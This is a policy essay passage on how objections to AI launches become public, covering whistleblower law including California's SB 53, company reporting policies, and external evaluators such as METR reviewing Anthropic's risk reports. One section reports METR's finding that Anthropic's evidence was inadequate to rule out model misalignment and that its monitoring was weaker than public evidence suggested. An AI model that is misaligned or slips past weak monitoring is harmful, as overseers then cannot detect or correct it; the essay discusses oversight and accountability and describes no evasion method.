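Some employees withhold their names even when their bosses agree with them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and other executives were among the signatories. On 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 people on the public list were anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but an employee who won't put their name to a statement alongside the chief executive's is unlikely to criticise a launch in public.

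A dismissal can silence colleagues whatever the reason for it. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister after she opposed adult mode. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation, "and that is its own message to everyone still inside the company". The firing may send that message even if OpenAI's account of it is true, because her colleagues cannot check that account.

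Hindsight distorts the evidence that becomes public, as it may have done with the GPT-4o update. A tester who noted a vague worry about each of ten updates will remember the one that came true, and months later may recall "something feels off" as "I told them it was dangerous". Managers have an incentive to remember the same warning as too vague to act on. Messages from before the launch would correct this only if they included the nine worries that didn't come true, and nobody has a reason to leak those.

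### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower law does little to help someone who objects to a launch. The main statute covering AI company employees in California protects people who report violations of the law to the government or inside the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that it does not protect disclosures about serious public safety risks if no law has been broken. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave an example that fits many of the public cases: a company could release a model without following its own safety protocol and still not violate any existing law.

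California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It covers employees of frontier model developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, they can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, and the company may not retaliate. The law also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework can now be violating the law, and staff may report it.

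SB 53 would not have covered most of the objections in the public cases. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Astra's hacking ability might qualify, but a flattering chatbot, an erotic chatbot or bad advice about scuba diving would not. The law's new protections also do not cover employees who go to the press. Individual reports to the attorney general may never become public, but from 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised summary information about them each year. Those summaries could be the first official evidence of how often employees of AI companies raise such concerns outside the company.

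Companies' internal reporting channels vary, and so do outsiders' grades for them. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which marked each item out of 10, gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Anthropic scored 10 for the range of people its policy protected but 0 for how easily they could find the policy, while OpenAI scored 3 for range and 10 for ease of finding. A month later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75 percent for its "speak-up culture" because its safety framework promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Both assessments graded documents, which reveal little about whether employees trust them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint.

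### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators may reveal more than whistleblowers do, because they don't depend on an aggrieved employee to come forward. In October 2026 METR, the nonprofit that reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor wording changes and improved part of its methodology, but kept all its conclusions.

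The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR (2026) had found a similar weakness in a review published in May. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small survey of how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

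METR now has much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to treat a METR team much like its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

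METR's first major report after the announcement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The motive is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster research could be dangerous, but readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

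Two versions of Anthropic's August report show what redaction can hide. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Outsiders know this only because METR saw both versions and had the right to discuss the difference.

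Critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any power it has. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave probably the best answer to the worry that evaluators are too friendly with AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that others can tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, though she accepted that redactions make complete openness impossible. Mowshowitz went further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) and urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

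OpenAI made similar arrangements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators mostly study risks and safeguards, and none is known to have counted release objections. With enough access, they could list every written objection to a company's launches over a year and what happened to each launch. That would show how often written objections succeeded without relying on who chose to talk, although it would miss spoken objections and any that employees were too afraid to make. The totals would not help a competitor build a better model, so Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions would not apply to them.
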